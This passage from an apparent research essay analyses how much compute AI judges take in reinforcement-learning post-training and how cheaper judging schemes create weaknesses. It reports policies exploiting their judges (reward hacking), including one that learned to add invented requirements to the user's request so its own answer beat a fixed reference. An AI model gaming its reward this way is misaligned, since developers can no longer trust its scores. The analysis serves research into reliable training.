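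These shares don't translate directly into time. The eight votes can run in parallel, so with enough spare GPUs they take little longer than one vote, while a single vote with eight times the reasoning takes about eight times as long. GPUs also do far fewer operations per second when generating text for a handful of answers than when processing a large batch, so a judge can occupy a lot of hardware while using little compute.

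### What developers have measured

Liu and colleagues compared judges that used different amounts of reasoning. They trained the policy on four machines with eight A100 GPUs each and ran a reasoning judge on another four. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge occupied its GPUs for 3,840 GPU-hours. Training a judge took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, and one judge could serve several policies, so most of the compute for judging went to running the judge. Because of the compute required, the researchers limited reasoning judges to 8 billion parameters, while judges that didn't reason went up to 14 billion.

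The researchers also tried a judge that compares answers in pairs. Eight answers to one question then require 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge reads each pair in both orders, instead of eight separate scores. Training took about six times as long on the same hardware. At that rate a 1,200-step run would take a month, and they didn't attempt larger experiments of this kind.

Even a judge that doesn't reason can take up most of the time in a training step. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter policy and a 32-billion-parameter judge each had a machine with eight H200 GPUs. Generating the answers took about 40 seconds per step, judging them 60 and updating the policy 15. Switching the judge to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs only about 3 billion of its parameters on each token, cut judging to 18 seconds. But the task was medical, and the same model graded medical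 criteria poorly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

Developers can reduce the delay by judging each answer as soon as the policy finishes it, while the policy is still writing others. With the figures above, perfect overlap would shorten the step from 115 seconds to 75 with the heavier judge and to 55 with the lighter one. Real systems gain less. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model judge lengthened each step by 79.9% compared with rule-based rewards, and that overlapping reduced the increase to 43.5%.

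Overlapping can even slow training if the judge gets its own GPUs, because the policy then has fewer. *StageBreaker* (2026) found that this arrangement slowed training on long videos by 20–29%. The reserved GPUs are also often underused. *RollPacker* (2025) describes systems that set aside a quarter of their GPUs for the judge, and measured average utilization of only about 23% on the GPU that ran a 7-billion-parameter judge. RollPacker puts the judge and the policy on the same GPUs instead. Some of the waiting is therefore an engineering problem, and a developer who fixes it could judge outputs more thoroughly without buying hardware.

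### Judging as a share of a fixed budget

Even with perfect scheduling, compute used for judging is not available for training. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide a run's compute into search (generating answers), learning (updating the policy) and reward (running the judge). They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with several kinds of reward. In the runs with the highest reward, learning took about 72% of the compute when the reward came from rules, and about 44% when it came from a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution.

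The way operations are counted nearly fixes in advance the share of a run's compute that goes to learning. Wilhelm and Kao trained only a small add-on to the weights and counted this as about 85% of the operations of full training. If generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 0.85 × 6 = 5.1, learning makes up 5.1/7.1, or 72%, of the compute in any run without a judge. Adding a 7-billion-parameter judge that reads every token lowers this to about 43%, however long the run is. Wilhelm and Kao themselves caution that the drop doesn't mean a policy with such a judge needs less learning.

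A proxy reward described as inexpensive also came out at 45%. By the same formula, that would require a reward model with more than 6 billion parameters, so either the proxy used more compute than the description suggests or the count includes a model the proxy didn't need.

By this calculation, the judge accounts for about 40% of all operations, even though it generates no text. The best policy trained with it scored 71.4% on 500 held-out mathematics problems, compared with 70.8% for the best policy trained on right-or-wrong rewards. With that many problems, the difference is well within the noise. Developers therefore have little reason to spend compute on a judge like this when an answer key exists.

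### Judges in published training runs

For tasks that rules can't check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using the policy itself as the judge. The policy reasons about each answer using a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. The larger version runs 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on each token. Because the policy is the judge, a larger policy means a larger judge, though a longer run doesn't give the judge more compute per answer. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but doesn't state in its account of post-training how long the judge reasons, how many votes it casts or how it compares answers. The judge may have the same blind spots as the policy, as Zhou's self-judging model did, but DeepSeek's judge also learns from a small set of human annotations.

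In *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu combines three kinds of reward: rules, reward models that output a score directly, and generative judges. Zhipu considers generative judges harder to exploit but noisier. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that the e-commerce company Shopee trained a policy with hundreds of billions of parameters against a frozen judge with only 8 billion. The judge reasons before deciding, and its task is easier because it can compare the policy's answer with a reference answer. The policy gets a reward of 1 if its answer is at least as good as the reference and 0 otherwise.

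NVIDIA's reports give the most detail, and they show that its choices changed within a year. For Nemotron 3 Nano, the judge was a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons about two answers, scores each from 1 to 5 and then ranks them. With 16 answers per question, comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, which NVIDIA considered too much compute. It instead arranged the answers in a circle and compared each only with the next, which took 16 comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same Qwen3 model as the judge but compared all pairs to get a better training signal.

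*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger policies increasingly exploited the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller or less capable. Reasoning judges reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained. NVIDIA therefore used more data to train a new judge built from the Ultra model, which uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token.

This is what the gap account predicts, and the policies involved were far larger than those in the controlled experiments. But NVIDIA published no measurements of the effect. A larger judge is also usually more accurate, so using one would make sense under the judge account too.

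For its next model, NVIDIA kept the large judge and saved compute in other ways. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it trained a variant of the Ultra judge with a penalty on long reasoning, and compared each answer with only one fixed answer from another company's model, Gemma 4 31B. The policy, Nemotron 3.5 Super, uses 12 billion parameters per token, and the judge uses more than four times as many. Liu and colleagues' gold scores would have favoured a smaller judge that reasons for longer, but those scores were too easy to exploit to settle which approach is better.

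NVIDIA's descriptions of these judges don't include the number of reasoning tokens, before or after the penalty, and don't mention repeated votes on the same comparison. Without those numbers, an outsider can't calculate the judge budget b for any of the runs or tell whether it grew with optimization pressure. The reports do show that developers choose very different ratios of judge size to policy size.

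### Savings and the weaknesses they open

Training a small judge to imitate a large one can save compute. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge based on a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned from 500 answers that GPT-4o had labelled, at a cost of about $2.43. Judging took 2.3 hours in a training run with this judge, compared with 25 hours with an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its verdicts. The policy trained with the small judge also scored higher, 0.643 compared with 0.594. But GPT-4o also did the final scoring, so these scores can't show whether the small judge inherited GPT-4o's errors.

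Training a judge can partly replace using more compute on each answer. In the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, training a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge raised its policy's best gold rating from 476 to 961 Elo. This was higher than the best rating with a trained reasoning judge of the same size, although the gold judge may have favoured answer-only judges. A small fine-tuned judge may also have gaps that a test on ordinary answers doesn't show.

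*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) compresses a judge's written evaluation into a sequence of internal states, so the judge generates much less text. But developers can no longer see warning signs such as the shrinking evaluations in Kenton and colleagues' runs.

Much of a judge's work is the same for every answer to a question, so a developer can do it once and cache the result. For example, Zhou's judge solves each problem itself, and that solution can be cached. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a stronger model writes the rubrics before training and a less expensive judge applies them at every step. Judging still takes up most of each step's time. Omissions in anything prepared in advance also remain for the whole run, during which the policy may learn to exploit them.

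Revising rubrics during training would address this, but it takes more compute. *AMARIS* (2026) analyses the policy's answers to update the rubrics, which takes about 676 seconds and 2.7 million tokens per step. Running this in the background removes most of the delay and barely affects the results, but it doesn't reduce token use.

Rubrics can also reduce the compute spent on judging. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes judges that check all criteria in one call from those that make a separate call for each. With ten criteria, the second kind makes ten times as many calls. In *MatrixReward* (2026), the judge compares two answers on every criterion in a single call. It is limited to 512 output tokens and instructed to return only the verdicts, so it has no room to work through any of the criteria in writing. The survey also suggests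 that local judges with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters can work without loss of fidelity if the rubric is precise enough, but the frozen-judge experiments with rubrics give reason to doubt this.

Comparing fewer answers has its own risks. In a circle, an answer's score can depend on which two neighbours it gets, although this is mostly random noise that training averages out. A fixed reference answer, which *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also uses, has a more systematic weakness. Once the policy beats the reference nearly every time, the scores within a group bunch together and no longer separate good answers from better ones. The policy may also learn to make the reference look bad. In Liu and colleagues' pairwise runs, it learned to add invented requirements to the user's request that its own answer met. This trick gains little when both answers come from the policy, because both can use it, but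 a fixed reference never does, so the policy keeps the advantage.

Escalation means that a small judge scores every answer and passes the doubtful ones to a larger judge. Suppose the larger judge uses 20 times as much compute and scores only the 10% of answers that the small judge scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Average compute per answer is then three times that of the small judge alone, compared with 20 times if the larger judge scored everything. Escalation works well on ordinary answers, but training reinforces whatever the small judge scores highly, so errors move out of the doubtful range. The neat wrong answer to the train-journey question scored 0.9, so it would never have reached the larger judge.

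Escalating the highest-scoring answer in each group would be better, since training will reinforce that answer most. With groups of 16, this would raise the average budget by a factor of 2.25. The policy would then train against the two judges combined and could still find errors that both accept.

Random audits don't require predicting where the errors are. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a related method to train a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent. A language-model judge rates each prediction on five criteria, and for some of the data a program also checks whether the prediction is right. The developers combine the two signals nine to one in favour of the judge, and report that the program's verdicts limit reward hacking. A policy could still learn to be accurate only on the kinds of task that have programs, which random audits would be more likely to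 catch. A small share of exact verdicts may also be too little, since Egashira and colleagues needed them on every second step to prevent collapse.

### Whether falling prices help

Judging is quickly getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI (2026) estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. After such a fall, a developer could afford far more scrutiny of each answer in a run of the same length and cost.

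But training the policy gets cheaper too, and developers may use the savings to train for longer. In the worked example, judging makes up 38% of compute. If the price of all computation falls 13-fold and total spending stays the same, the developer can generate 13 times as many answers, but only by keeping the judge's compute per answer unchanged. That is enough if b\* is constant, and almost enough if it grows logarithmically with a small coefficient. If b\* grows with the square root of the number of answers, judging 13 times as many answers would take 3.6 times as much compute per answer. The developer could then afford only about 7.7 times as many answers, and judging's share of compute would rise to 63%. If no finite budget is enough beyond some level of optimization pressure, lower prices only let developers reach that level sooner.

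Epoch AI's estimate reflects both better models and cheaper computation, so a developer also gets a more capable judge at the same price. Under the judge account, this is a gain if the benchmark improvement carries over to answers optimized to fool the judge. Under the gap account, improvement in the policy cancels much of that gain.

Some of the most valuable checks don't get cheaper when these prices fall, because an expert still takes about as long to read a grant proposal, and a laboratory still takes about as long to repeat an experiment. As generating answers gets cheaper, a fixed budget for such checks covers a shrinking share of what the policy produces.
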